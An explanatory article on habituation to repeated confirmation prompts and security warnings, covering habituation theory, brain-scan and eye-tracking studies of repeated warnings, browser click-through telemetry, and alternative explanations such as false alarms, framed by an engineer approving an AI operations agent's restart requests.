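# Habituation to repeated confirmation prompts and warning dialogs

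## Confirmation prompts, security warnings and habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus because the stimulus repeats. Scientists have studied it for more than eighty years, mostly in reflexes. For example, a cat turns its head towards a ringing bell but stops after enough rings. Computer security researchers later used the idea to explain why people click through dialogs without reading them.

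One such dialog appears in Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a documentation page for an AI agent that manages cloud software. The agent reports that high memory usage is slowing an application, proposes a restart, warns that this may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and offers Approve and Deny buttons. An engineer seeing this prompt for the first time will probably read the application's name, check whether memory use really is high, and think about who needs the service at that hour. Suppose she approves, the restart works, and fifty-eight more such requests over the next two months also turn out well. When the sixtieth appears, she may press Approve as soon as she recognises the box, and may not notice if it names a different application, one that handles customers' payments.

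### Prompts, warnings and notifications

The restart request is a confirmation prompt, a dialog that holds an action until a person approves or refuses it. It lets them stop an action that would be harmful or hard to undo. Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide from the Windows 7 period, describes the older desktop version, in which the user starts an action, such as deleting a file, and the program asks whether to go ahead. Unless the user clicked by mistake, the answer is yes, because they have just given the command. With an agent's prompt, the agent has chosen the action and the engineer may be hearing of it for the first time, so she has a real decision to make.

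A security warning is a dialog saying that an action may be dangerous, such as visiting a suspect site or granting an app access to data. Microsoft's *Warning Messages*, a companion guide, defines warnings by the risk of losing data, money, privacy, access to a system or a significant amount of time. The categories overlap, and the restart request arguably belongs to both because it mentions downtime. A passive notification, such as a balloon reporting that an update has finished, doesn't block the user, who can ignore it at least for a while.

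That difference affects how attention can be measured. People can leave a notification unread and do nothing, but they still click confirmation prompts they haven't read, and the log records those clicks the same way as considered approvals. The usual measures are adherence, which means doing what a warning advises, and the click-through rate, which is the share of displayed warnings or prompts that people approve or bypass. Neither measure directly shows whether anyone read the text.

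The agent in the example is an AI operations agent, which diagnoses faults in running software and proposes or carries out repairs. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent documentation* describes one such agent, which investigates root causes and proposes mitigations within approval workflows that the customer defines. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large software services running.) Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), offers a similar product that combines monitoring data, code and recent deployment records. The people who work alongside these agents include on-call engineers, who take turns being available at any hour to respond when a service fails. When AWS announced its agent, it described engineers under pressure to find a cause quickly while they read several monitoring tools, review recent releases and coordinate other teams. Confirmation prompts that arrive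 during an incident compete with these tasks for the engineers' attention.

Microsoft advises customers to require approval at first, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then let it act alone wherever they always approve. This is sensible if the engineers were reading the recommendations, but if they stopped in the first week, their approvals are weak evidence of how well the agent performs.

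### What habituation is

The standard description of habituation dates from 1966, when the physiologists Thompson and Spencer identified nine regularities in the animal research. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, by Davis and Egger, gives the full list. Rankin and colleagues revised it in 2009, changing little and adding a tenth item, according to *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019). *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, quotes the 2009 definition of habituation as a decline in a behavioural response that results from repeated stimulation and does not involve sensory adaptation, sensory fatigue or motor fatigue.

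The exclusions rule out the possibility that the sense organ has stopped registering the stimulus or that the muscles have tired. Davis and Egger use the cat to show how an experimenter can exclude both. After the cat stops turning towards the bell, the bell still evokes the same electrical activity in the early part of its auditory system. If a mouse then runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn again. The ears and neck still work, so the change must lie somewhere between them.

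Four of the regularities matter most for dialogs.

The response declines with repetition, usually along a negative exponential curve, R(n) = F + (R(1) − F) × q^(n−1), where R(n) is the response to the nth presentation, F is the floor at which it settles, and q is a fraction between 0 and 1. If q is 0.7, an illustrative value, 83 percent of the whole decline has happened by the sixth presentation. On such a curve, the engineer's response to her sixth prompt is much closer to her response to the sixtieth than to the first. Faster repetition gives a faster decline, but the decline may not last as well. In a 1970 study of the startle response in rats, Davis found that closely spaced sounds produced the quicker drop during exposure, but when he tested all the animals at the same spacing, those that had heard the sounds further apart showed the greater reduction. Dialogs are very different from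 sounds that startle rats, but if the same pattern holds, a burst of prompts during one outage would dull attention quickly, while the same number spread over a longer period would dull it more lastingly.

The response recovers, at least partly, after a period without the stimulus. It tends to decline sooner after each round of repetition and rest, and repeating the stimulus after the response has reached its lowest level can delay recovery. The item that Rankin and colleagues added covers long-term habituation, which lasts for hours, days or weeks.

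Generalisation is the spread of habituation from one stimulus to others that resemble it. An engineer who has stopped reading an agent's restart requests may therefore skim its first request to delete a disk, if that request appears in the same box with the same buttons.

The response also returns when the stimulus changes, in two separate ways. A person may respond strongly to the new stimulus. She may also respond more strongly to the old stimulus when it next appears, which researchers call dishabituation. A redesigned warning could therefore draw attention without restoring attention to the familiar ones.

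### Two theories of the decline

The Russian physiologist E. N. Sokolov proposed that the decline occurs because the brain builds a model of a repeated stimulus and compares each new stimulus with it. If the two match, higher brain centres inhibit the orienting response, the reflex that directs attention to changes in the surroundings; otherwise the response occurs. On this account, the response depends on how much a prompt differs from the stored model, and one altered word in an otherwise identical box is a small difference.

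Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, instead proposed a dual-process theory, in which repeated stimulation sets off two processes that develop independently in the nervous system: habituation, which weakens the response, and sensitisation, which strengthens it. Behaviour reflects their net effect. Sensitisation is a general state of arousal that grows with the intensity of the stimulus, which explains why responses to very strong stimuli may not decline at all and why some responses rise before they fall. Part of their evidence came from leg reflexes in cats whose spinal cords were no longer connected to the brain. Habituation of these reflexes cannot depend on a comparison in higher brain centres, so Sokolov's mechanism cannot explain all habituation, though it may still apply to human attention.

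The theories differ on dishabituation. For Sokolov, a novel event disrupts the habituation process. For Groves and Thompson, habituation stays in place and a burst of arousal temporarily masks it. If they are right, people whose arousal rises most should also show the largest return of the response. Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, tested this with 24 students. Each heard ten identical tones, one tone of a different pitch, and then the original again, at intervals of 13 to 15 seconds, while electrodes recorded the skin's electrical conductance. Brief jumps in conductance measured the orienting response, and the slow background level measured arousal. The jumps shrank over the ten tones, grew for the odd tone, and were larger for the original tone afterwards than they had been just before. Arousal also rose after the odd tone, but the correlation between the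 two increases was only 0.21 when students just listened and 0.17 when they counted the tones, and neither figure was statistically significant. Steiner and Barry concluded in favour of Sokolov. With only 24 students, however, a true correlation of about 0.5 remains possible, so the result counts against Groves and Thompson's dual-process account of dishabituation but doesn't rule it out.

In the same experiment, the students' responses were larger throughout and declined less steadily when they had to count the tones. Giving people even a trivial reason to attend to a stimulus slows habituation to it.

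Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, brought both theories to computer dialogs. They reasoned that a polymorphic warning, one whose appearance changes from one display to the next, should keep failing to match the stored model and so keep some of its hold on attention. (They credit the stored model to the dual-process theory, but the idea is Sokolov's.)

Neither theory obviously accounts for the setting in which a stimulus appears. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can be specific to the context in which it developed. The psychologist Allan Wagner explained this by proposing that the surroundings come to predict the stimulus, and that an expected stimulus has less effect. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues reproduced all ten regularities in computer simulations of Wagner's model, although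 they did not fit the simulations to any particular dataset. If Wagner is right, an engineer who ignores a prompt in her usual console might read the same prompt in an unfamiliar window.

### Other causes of quick approval

People often use "approval fatigue" to describe someone approving without review after many requests, whatever the cause. Habituation is one possible cause, and researchers have sometimes been quick to infer it. Vance and colleagues list eleven earlier studies of security warnings, seven of which inferred habituation without measuring it. In one of those seven, by Krol and colleagues in 2012, 81 percent of participants ignored a download warning, and 56 percent of those who ignored it later attributed this to seeing warnings every day. That answer is consistent with habituation, but someone who had decided that such warnings are usually wrong could just as easily give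 it.

The everyday phrase suggests that tiredness is the explanation. A new stimulus can distinguish tiredness from habituation, because it restores a habituated response but not a tired one. Rest alone can't, because both lift after a break. The new stimulus should be no louder or brighter than the old one, since a siren would also rouse an exhausted engineer. Steiner and Barry's odd tone differed from the others in pitch, not volume. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) included a similar check in the brain-imaging study *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, scattering twenty images shown only once among images shown six times. The single images drew stronger responses than the final showings of the repeated ones, which general tiredness would not produce. Outside the laboratory, one could compare an engineer at the start of a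 shift who has seen sixty restart prompts with an engineer ten hours into a shift who is seeing their first.

Habit sounds similar to habituation, but it concerns action, not attention. A habit is a learned sequence of acts that a particular cue sets off automatically, such as clicking Approve when the box appears. Habituation, as Vance and colleagues point out, requires no action. A colleague who only watched the sixty prompts over the engineer's shoulder could habituate to them without acquiring a habit of clicking. Eye tracking helps distinguish the two, since a habituated person looks at the text less, while someone acting from habit may look at it and click anyway. Swapping the two buttons is another test, because someone acting from habit will reach for the old position. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón found in 2007 that people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when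 its buttons changed places. They attributed the gain to reduced habituation, but moving the buttons would also have interrupted a habit.

Quick approval is sometimes reasonable. Microsoft advises designers to remove a confirmation if users will choose the same response about 98 percent of the time, with possible exceptions for security, legal and safety matters. Users can reason similarly. Suppose that careful reading takes 20 seconds and catches every bad request, that one request in fifty is bad, and that a bad one takes ten minutes to repair. Reading then saves an average of 12 seconds per prompt but takes 20, so skipping it is the better policy. If the mistake would take an hour to repair, reading saves 72 seconds and becomes the better policy. One way to test whether quick approval reflects judgement or habituation is to tell people that errors have become more common or more serious,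 without changing the dialog. A judgement should change with this information, whereas habituation should persist because the dialog is the same. The test separates the two imperfectly, since the information may also make the prompt matter more to people, and they habituate more slowly to things that matter to them.

The last possibility is that the person never understood the prompt. Microsoft reproduces an Internet Explorer security dialog that advised against displaying a page but did not explain the danger, and comments that users could not possibly answer its question intelligently. This kind of failure is present at the first display, so researchers who record only the sixtieth response will mistake it for a decline. Asking newcomers to explain in their own words what they are about to approve would expose it. Rewriting the text would also expose it, because clearer wording should help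 people who have never seen the dialog before, while a new colour or layout should not.

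## How the brain responds less to a repeated warning

Researchers can't tell from clicks alone whether people approve a prompt quickly because of habituation or for another reason, so they looked for ways to measure attention itself. Starting in 2014, a group based mainly at Brigham Young University put people in brain scanners and repeatedly showed them the same security warnings. In some experiments, the group also recorded where people looked.

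### What the scanner and the eye tracker measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, by detecting the change in oxygenation when active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood. Software divides the brain into cubes about 3 millimetres on each side and estimates how much the signal in each cube rose when a particular image appeared. The method is good at showing where activity changes but poor at showing when. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the whole brain once every two seconds.

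Repetition suppression is a fall in the brain's measured response to an image when the image appears again. Researchers read it as a sign of habituation because in both cases the response shrinks while the stimulus stays the same. They have found it with electrodes in single cells and with scanners, at intervals from milliseconds to days, according to the appendices to the 2018 paper by Vance and colleagues.

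Researchers disagree about what causes repetition suppression, the brain's weaker response to a repeated image. One explanation is that the nerve cells that responded to the first showing have not yet recovered by the second. Another, close to Sokolov's and Wagner's theories of habituation, is that the brain predicts what it will see next and responds less when the prediction is correct. Kirwan and colleagues cite experiments that support the prediction explanation, including one from 2008 in which suppression depended on how often viewers expected images to repeat. They also cite a review that found some contribution from both causes. The definition of habituation excludes sensory fatigue, so suppression that came only from unrecovered cells would not count. In the warning experiments, however, the same image typically returned after minutes, a long time for a cell to need to recover from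 a three-second picture.

An eye tracker records where a person is looking, in these experiments 1,000 times a second. The eye jumps from point to point on a page and takes in detail during the brief rests between jumps, which researchers call fixations. People make fewer fixations on images they have seen before and inspect fewer parts of them, even when they do not consciously recognise the images. Unlike a log of approvals, a record of eye movements can therefore distinguish a glance from a careful reading.

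### A sharp drop at the second exposure

The best-known of these experiments is by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. They recruited 25 native English speakers from a university. Each viewed 560 images in the scanner, according to the Ars Technica news report *MRIs show our brains shutting down when we see security prompts* (2015). Some warnings looked the same every time, while others were polymorphic, with colours, text or shapes that changed between showings.

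Activity in the visual processing areas fell steeply at the second exposure to an unchanged warning and kept falling afterwards. The news report quotes the researchers describing a "precipitous drop" after one repetition and a "large overall drop" after thirteen. A large early drop followed by smaller ones fits the negative exponential curve. The headline about brains shutting down is an overstatement, because the response weakened but did not stop. Activity fell less with polymorphic warnings.

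The second part of the study took place outside the scanner, on laptops, and used mouse movements to estimate attention. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) describes such an experiment, in which 80 participants worked on their own computers. According to a Temple University report (2017) on a talk by Kirwan, people installed Chrome extensions, each of which displayed a window asking for permissions that ranged from mild to deeply worrying. The researchers assumed that someone who moved the pointer straight to the "Agree" button was paying less attention than someone whose pointer wandered over the text first. By that measure, people habituated less to polymorphic windows than to unchanging ones.

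This experiment has a great advantage over the scans because people were using the dialog, but its measure is weaker. Many people keep the pointer still while they read, and a straight path may only show that they have learned where the button is, which would be habit rather than habituation. A window that jiggles or grows as it opens might also bend the pointer's path without anyone reading more of the warning. The result agrees with the scans but would be hard to interpret without them.

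Böck (2015), in *fighting designs in habituation since 1883*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, called the result plausible but gave reasons to distrust it. The study had few participants and relied on brain scans, and probably nobody had replicated it or registered its analysis in advance. Later work partly answers the concern about replication. The same group found repetition suppression again in new experiments, and Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues (2016), in *Your Memory is Working Against You*, found a matching decline with an eye tracker in a single session. But largely the same people ran these replications, using similar pictures and similar students, so a replication by an independent laboratory would add more than another brain scan by the Utah group.

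### Warnings compared with ordinary software images

If warnings carry a sense of danger, people might habituate to them more slowly than to an ordinary program window. Kirwan and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 22 people aged 20 to 27. Participants saw images that included 20 security warnings and 20 pictures of programs such as Word and Excel, each shown six times for three seconds. To keep participants attentive, the researchers asked them to press a key to say whether each image was common or uncommon in their experience.

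Activity changed with repetition in fifteen areas of the brain. In thirteen of these, it declined through all six showings. The authors describe the decline as linear, but it could still be consistent with the steep early drop found in 2015, since a test for a linear trend can also detect a curve that falls quickly and then slowly. They note that other studies found the greatest loss in the first few exposures, and that six showings were too few to locate the point where the response levels off.

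Software pictures drew more activity in visual areas, while warnings drew more in three areas towards the front of the brain. One of these was the right anterior insula, which researchers associate with general arousal and with anticipating unpleasant events. Warnings had this effect even though participants knew that they were mock-ups and had nothing to do with their own property. Yet the response to warnings in these frontal areas shrank at about the same rate as the response to software pictures. This suggests that a warning's learned association with danger makes the initial response stronger but does not keep repetition from weakening it.

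In part of the visual system on both sides of the brain, the response to software pictures fell faster than the response to warnings. This is the experiment's only sign that warnings resist habituation, and it is weak. The general test for a difference in how responses to the two kinds of image changed over six showings found none in any of the fifteen brain areas. The difference appeared only when Kirwan and colleagues compared straight-line trends. The software pictures also covered about four times the area of the warnings. The researchers adjusted for size statistically, but a crowded program window contains more to look at than a warning box, so the response to it may have had more room to fall.

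In contrast, an earlier paper from the same group, *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2014), reported that repetition reduced activity for both kinds of image but that habituation was more severe for security warnings. Both papers found that the response to warnings declines, so designers can't assume that calling a dialog a warning will keep people reading it. Whether the response to warnings declines faster than the response to other images remains open.

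### Five days in the scanner

People normally see warnings over weeks, with nights and weekends in between, and a single session can't show whether the brain's response recovers overnight. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned the same people at the same time of day on five consecutive days, while also tracking their eye movements. They recruited 16 participants but lost one because of a scanner malfunction, which left eight men and seven women aged 19 to 29.

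The researchers collected 40 images of real warnings, such as alerts about malicious websites, problems with a site's security certificate and unsigned software. For each participant, they randomly assigned 20 to stay the same throughout and 20 to be polymorphic. Each unchanging warning appeared four times a day, at random points in the sequence. Each polymorphic warning also appeared four times a day, once with a warning symbol, once with a red background, once jiggling and once zooming larger. Participants also saw 20 pictures of ordinary software four times a day each, plus 20 software pictures that were new each day and shown only once. That makes 260 images a day, including 160 warnings, and by Friday each warning had appeared 20 times.

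Every image stayed on the screen for three seconds, and participants rated the severity of its content on a four-point scale by pressing a button.

The fresh pictures, like the images that Kirwan and colleagues showed only once, were meant to rule out tiredness. That earlier check worked except in the right anterior insula, where fresh pictures did not draw reliably more activity than the last showing of the warnings. Vance and colleagues describe the comparison as part of their design but publish no separate figures for it. Without those figures, we can't tell whether participants were losing interest in the warnings or in the whole experiment, which matters most for the changes from one day to the next.

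The eye tracker recorded a clear decline over the week. The averages below, from Vance and colleagues, combine static and polymorphic warnings.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of fixations | 9.1 | 8.08 | 8.09 | 7.71 | 7.35 |
| Mean total fixation time (milliseconds) | 2,350 | 2,204 | 2,136 | 2,113 | 2,081 |

The number of fixations fell by 19 percent, with more than half of that drop coming between the first and second days. Total fixation time fell by only 11 percent because each fixation became slightly longer. Even on the last day, people fixated on the image for more than two of the three seconds available. The 2017 paper calls the drop in attention dramatic and opens by observing that habituation can reach a point where users hardly see a warning. Nobody in this experiment came close to that, but participants had to give a rating and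 had nothing else to look at, so they had good reason to keep their eyes on the screen.

Within a day, brain activity declined from the first showing to the fourth in six regions, including the visual areas on both sides. The search for regions where activity declined steadily from Monday to Friday found the left and right insula but not the visual areas. Because the insula is linked to arousal, some of this decline may reflect people getting used to lying in a noisy scanner. The eye movements are better evidence that the response to the warnings themselves weakened over the week, though that evidence also lacks a comparison with fresh pictures.

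### Recovery overnight

After each night without warnings, participants looked at them slightly more again, fixating on a warning an average of 0.37 more times at its first showing of the new day than at its last showing the day before. Activity in the visual areas and part of the frontal lobes also rose overnight.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of overnight recovery. Within a session, the number of fixations on a warning fell by about 0.25 each time it reappeared, so it was down by about 0.75 at the fourth appearance. It recovered roughly half of that loss overnight, so each day started lower than the one before. The net loss was about 0.4 of a fixation per day, or 1.6 over four days, which is close to the measured fall of 1.75.

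Vance and colleagues expected recovery to weaken over the week, because each day should strengthen the brain's stored model of the warning. It may have weakened, but the evidence is mixed. In the brain scans, recovery was significant on most days but not on the fifth, and there was no reliable downward trend. For the number of fixations, they count the prediction as supported at the 5 percent level, but their reported chi-squared value of 2.64 with one degree of freedom corresponds to a probability of about 10 percent. The trend in fixation time was much clearer.

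### What changing the appearance did

People also looked less at polymorphic warnings as the week went on, but the decline was slower than for static warnings. In the statistical model of the eye movements, each additional showing reduced fixations by 0.115 for static warnings and 0.091 for polymorphic ones. By the twentieth showing, the total reduction was about 2.2 fixations for static warnings and about 1.7 for polymorphic ones. According to Temple University's report of Kirwan's talk, repetition suppression occurred for static warnings and not for polymorphic ones, but the published results support only a difference in rate.

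The gain of half a fixation is modest and concerns only the rate of decline. Participants could not fix their eyes on the animated versions while they moved, so polymorphic warnings began with fewer fixations. The researchers corrected for this by setting the starting points equal. Their data therefore show that people lost interest in polymorphic warnings more slowly, but not that they looked at them more in total. The advantage was also less certain for fixation time. The appendix lists the prediction for a single session as supported, although the difference it reports has a p-value above 0.05.

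Two further predictions by Vance and colleagues failed. They expected the response to polymorphic warnings, which change in appearance, to recover more overnight, because a changing warning would leave a weaker model in memory that faded faster. They also expected this recovery to hold up better over the week. Overnight recovery was no stronger for polymorphic warnings in the brain scans, the number of fixations or fixation time, and it held up no better over the week. These results count against the idea that variation weakens the memory of a warning, and they fit a simpler account in which each new version matches the memory less well when it appears. The evidence is not conclusive, because the response to polymorphic warnings had declined less during the day and so had less to regain at night, and because fifteen people are too few to rule out a small difference.

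The sample size also affects the positive findings. Vance and colleagues calculated that four participants would be enough, based on a pilot study in which repetition had a very large effect. That calculation covers the basic decline but not the smaller difference between static and polymorphic warnings. The tests on the brain data also have 597 degrees of freedom, which suggests that the analysis treated 600 measurements (15 people, five days, four showings and two kinds of warning) as nearly independent. Forty measurements from one person provide much less information than one measurement from each of forty people. The basic decline is probably strong enough to survive a stricter test, but the differences between polymorphic and static warnings across days, found in some brain regions with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03, might not be.

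The way the researchers found those regions raises a related problem. They searched the whole brain for places that showed the predicted difference and then tested for the difference in the same places, which biased the second test toward finding it. Their search also accepted voxels, the small cubes of the scan, at a threshold of p < .02 before requiring 40 of them to lie together. Kirwan and colleagues later used a stricter threshold of p < .001. When Vance and colleagues tested recovery, they used regions chosen for showing recovery in general, not for showing a difference between the two kinds of warning. Polymorphic warnings had no advantage in this fairer comparison. The experiment's best evidence that changing a warning's appearance helps is the slower decline in the number of fixations, which did not depend on any search of the brain.

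### Inattention or efficient recognition

Vance and colleagues conclude from the scans that habituation is an automatic response of the brain, not wilful carelessness, and that training people to try harder will therefore not be enough. They may be right about training, but the scans don't establish that the decline was involuntary. A person who decides that she knows a picture and stops inspecting it will also make fewer fixations, and her visual areas will have less new detail to process. The close agreement between the eye tracker and the scanner is also weaker corroboration than it seems, because fewer eye movements can themselves reduce activity in visual areas. One could test whether the decline is automatic by paying participants to notice small changes in the warnings. If their responses still fell as fast, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

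People may also process a repeated warning less because they have become more efficient at recognizing it. Someone who sees the same certificate warning for the twentieth time may know what it contains from a single glance and lose nothing by skipping the rest. The participants' ratings are compatible with this. They rated 99.8 percent of the images and, on average, judged warnings more severe than software pictures, so they were evidently still telling the two apart. If a person's rating of a given warning stayed the same from Monday to Friday while her fixations declined, that would suggest efficient recognition, whereas ratings that drifted or became random would suggest inattention. Vance and colleagues report only the overall averages.

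Kirwan and colleagues found some evidence of inattention. Activity rose with repetition in two areas, the precuneus and the posterior cingulate cortex. Both belong to the default mode network, which becomes more active when people disengage from a task and their minds wander. Activity in the precuneus was also correlated with activity in other parts of this network. Earlier research had linked such increases to poorer memory of the images afterwards. However, nearby areas respond more strongly to familiar pictures than to new ones, so part of the rise could come from recognition. A memory test might have distinguished inattention from recognition, but the experiment did not include one.

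The 2018 paper concedes that a user may pay less attention to a warning and still do what it advises, because she recognises it and has already decided to act safely. The researchers therefore added a three-week experiment with an app store, in which people had to accept or refuse risky permissions. Participants in the scanner only looked at pictures of warnings and rated them, with no task to interrupt and nothing at risk.

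The scanner sessions also showed warnings at an unnatural pace, with 160 in about fifteen minutes, whereas users of the app store saw fewer than five a day. If people habituate like the rats in Davis's startle experiments, this crowding makes the response fall faster during the session but makes the effect less lasting. The rating task probably slowed habituation, since even counting tones did so in Steiner and Barry's students. We therefore cannot tell from these experiments how many prompts an engineer would have to see before she stopped reading them. Vance and colleagues argue that the crowding made their test of polymorphic warnings more demanding, and that the design should work even better at a realistic rate. That is possible, but when warnings are days apart, the response to a static one has time to recover, so a changing appearance has less to add.

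Inattention and efficient recognition lead to different behaviour only when a dialog's content changes while its appearance stays the same. For example, an engineer who recognises prompts efficiently will notice that the sixtieth restart request names the payments application, while one who has stopped attending will not. The five-day experiment varied the appearance of some warnings but kept each warning's message the same. The appendix suggests that habituated users may fail to notice that a warning is new, but participants never saw a new message in a familiar-looking warning, so the experiment could not show whether they would miss it.

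## How repetition changes what people click, and how it spreads to other dialogs

People can look less at a warning and still follow its advice, so the scanner experiments don't establish whether repetition changes decisions. Web browsers provide evidence on this, because they show security warnings to millions of people who are busy with something else, and some of those people let the browser report what they click. These reports cover far more real decisions than a laboratory study could, but they rarely show why someone clicked or how often that person had seen the warning before.

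### Twenty-five million browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, the first large study of this kind, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted 25,405,944 security warnings shown in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox between late April and early July 2013, and recorded whether users clicked through or left. Some warnings concerned malware (sites that may install harmful software) or phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords). Both browsers show these warnings for sites on a list maintained by Google, which is very rarely wrong. Others were certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity from its certificate, a digital document used to prove that identity. The cause may be an attacker intercepting the connection, or just an administrator who forgot to renew the certificate.

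Firefox users clicked through 7.2 percent of malware warnings, 9.1 percent of phishing warnings and 33 percent of certificate warnings. The figures for Chrome were 23.2, 18 and 70.2 percent. Most users heeded every kind of warning except Chrome's certificate warning, though many security experts had believed that users ignore nearly all warnings.

Click-through rates for Chrome's certificate warnings also varied with the type of error. In 56 percent of the warnings, the certificate came from an issuer the browser did not trust, and people clicked through 81.8 percent of these. Certificates that named a different site made up 25 percent, with a click-through rate of 62.8 percent. Expired certificates made up 17.6 percent, with a rate of 57.4 percent. People clicked through the most common error most often, and also fastest. About half of the click-throughs for an untrusted issuer came within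 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a wrong name and 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate.

Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of "warning fatigue". Habituation predicts the pattern, but three error types are weak evidence for it because they differ in more than frequency. A site with an untrusted certificate triggers the warning on every visit, whereas an expired certificate often belongs to a site that worked normally last week, so the warning may surprise users, as Akhawe and Felt point out. People respond more strongly to surprising stimuli, but a sudden change in a familiar site is also a good reason to be careful.

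They doubted that untrusted certificates were simply more common on unimportant sites, because Firefox users who reached the final dialog for accepting a faulty certificate confirmed it at similar rates for all the main errors, between 80 and 88 percent. This check is weaker than it looks, because those users had already clicked two buttons to proceed, and anyone deterred by the importance of the site had probably left by then.

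Chrome also counted repeat visits differently from Firefox. At that time it forgot a user's decision and repeated the warning, while Firefox by default remembered it permanently. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one faulty site after a warning but visits another nine times. Her click-through rate is 50 percent in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome, though she made the same choices in both. Chrome's 16.7 million certificate warnings came from about 4.5 million installations, an average of 3.7 each in roughly five weeks, and Google's researchers later reported that most users see no more than one a month. A small group of people therefore probably saw a large share of the warnings. They may have been the most habituated users, or they may have included employees who connect every day to an internal server and know why its certificate fails.

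Other figures suggest that at least some users were thinking. People who opened Firefox's final dialog unticked the box that would have stored the exception permanently in 21.3 percent of cases. Linux users clicked through 34.8 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, against 8.9 percent for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technically skilled people are more willing to take the risk, which would be overconfidence rather than habituation.

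### Consent dialogs that resemble licence agreements

In an experiment reported in *Trained to accept*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They varied three features of the dialog in a 2 × 2 × 3 design, which made twelve versions. If the users were evenly divided, about 6,700 saw each version, enough to detect differences of two or three percentage points.

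People consented less often when the request was polite or when the button labels indicated that the decision was voluntary. This was unexpected, because social psychologists had found that politeness makes people more likely to comply. In Böhme and Köpsell's data, politeness did seem to help a little, but a stronger effect outweighed it. People accepted the dialog more readily when it resembled an end-user licence agreement, the legal text they must accept before using a program. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that people seemed to have habituated to these coercive dialogs and now accepted anything similar without thinking.

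The experiment varied how closely the dialog resembled a licence agreement, but not how many such agreements participants had already accepted. If habituation causes the effect, it should be strongest in people who have accepted the most, and comparing the versions can't test that. People who recognise the format may also accept because they think they can't use the program otherwise, as is usually true with a licence. A button that presents the decision as voluntary corrects this belief, so it could lower consent by improving understanding, without changing attention.

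### An explanation that few studies tested

Like several other researchers, Böhme and Köpsell inferred habituation from behaviour that habituation would explain. Vance and colleagues identified seven studies that did this, including three that later authors often cite.

In 2008, Egelman and colleagues sent phishing emails to 60 people who thought they were taking part in a study of online shopping. People who recognised the browser's phishing warning were more likely to disregard it. One explained that it "looked like warnings I see at work which I know to ignore". The researchers attributed the correlation to habituation, but this participant described a belief about the warnings, which may have been correct for the ones at work. The participant also seems to have mistaken one warning for another, which could happen the first time a warning appeared.

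A year later, Sunshine and colleagues had 100 people look up information on their bank's website and a library's, both of which showed certificate warnings. Depending on the browser, between 55 and 90 percent clicked through the warning at the bank and between 60 and 100 percent at the library. Participants remembered how they had answered an earlier warning and gave the same answer again, even when the risk was different. The literature also describes this as habituation, although someone could read the whole warning and still choose to reuse an earlier answer.

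Krol and colleagues' 2012 study of download warnings relied on participants' own explanations, but people who have stopped noticing something can't reliably report when or why they stopped.

None of the three studies compared the same person's responses to early and late displays, or randomly assigned people to see a warning more or fewer times. The laboratory setting may also have raised the click-through rates. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues in which 53 percent of 57 participants clicked through a warning on a bank's site, but only 36 percent of those using their own accounts did. In a 2011 study modelled on Sunshine's, 46 percent of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

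Reviews have tended to drop these qualifications. Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini (2023) write in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* that habituation can carry over from one computer system to another, citing the studies by Sunshine and Egelman. The claim may be true, but those studies don't establish it. Better evidence came from pop-up experiments that varied the number of exposures, and from the three-week app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, in which adherence fell as the same people kept seeing permission warnings.

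### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

The main alternative explanation to habituation is that people ignore warnings because the warnings are usually wrong. In 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz argued that each false alarm makes a warning system less credible, so people pay less attention to the next alarm and do less to protect themselves. Researchers call this the false-alarm effect.

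Ignoring certificate warnings could be sensible. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which 20 percent of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning because they were misconfigured. Nobody knows how many warnings result from real attacks. Suppose one in 10,000 does, and that leaving a site and finding the information elsewhere takes two minutes. Someone who always leaves will then spend 20,000 minutes, or about 330 hours, for each attack she avoids. Unless an attack would harm her more than losing that time, she is better off clicking through. Reading the warning would help only if the text let her tell an attack from a configuration mistake.

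This account fits the broad pattern in the telemetry. People mostly heeded malware and phishing warnings, which are nearly always right, and were more likely to disregard certificate warnings, which are often wrong. It fits Sunshine's results less well, because click-through was only five to ten percentage points lower at the bank than at the library catalogue, although a reasonable person should be much more careful with a bank account.

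The false-alarm effect and habituation are easy to confuse because false alarms also repeat. The false-alarm effect requires a person to learn or believe that an alarm was false, whereas habituation requires only repeated exposure. Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember* (2016), cite brain scans of people viewing repeated warnings as evidence that the false-alarm effect can develop quickly. But the pictures shown in the scanner didn't warn of anything, so none of them could be false. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could show everyone the same number of warnings and vary how many are true. If people respond less with repetition even when every warning is true, false alarms can't be the reason.

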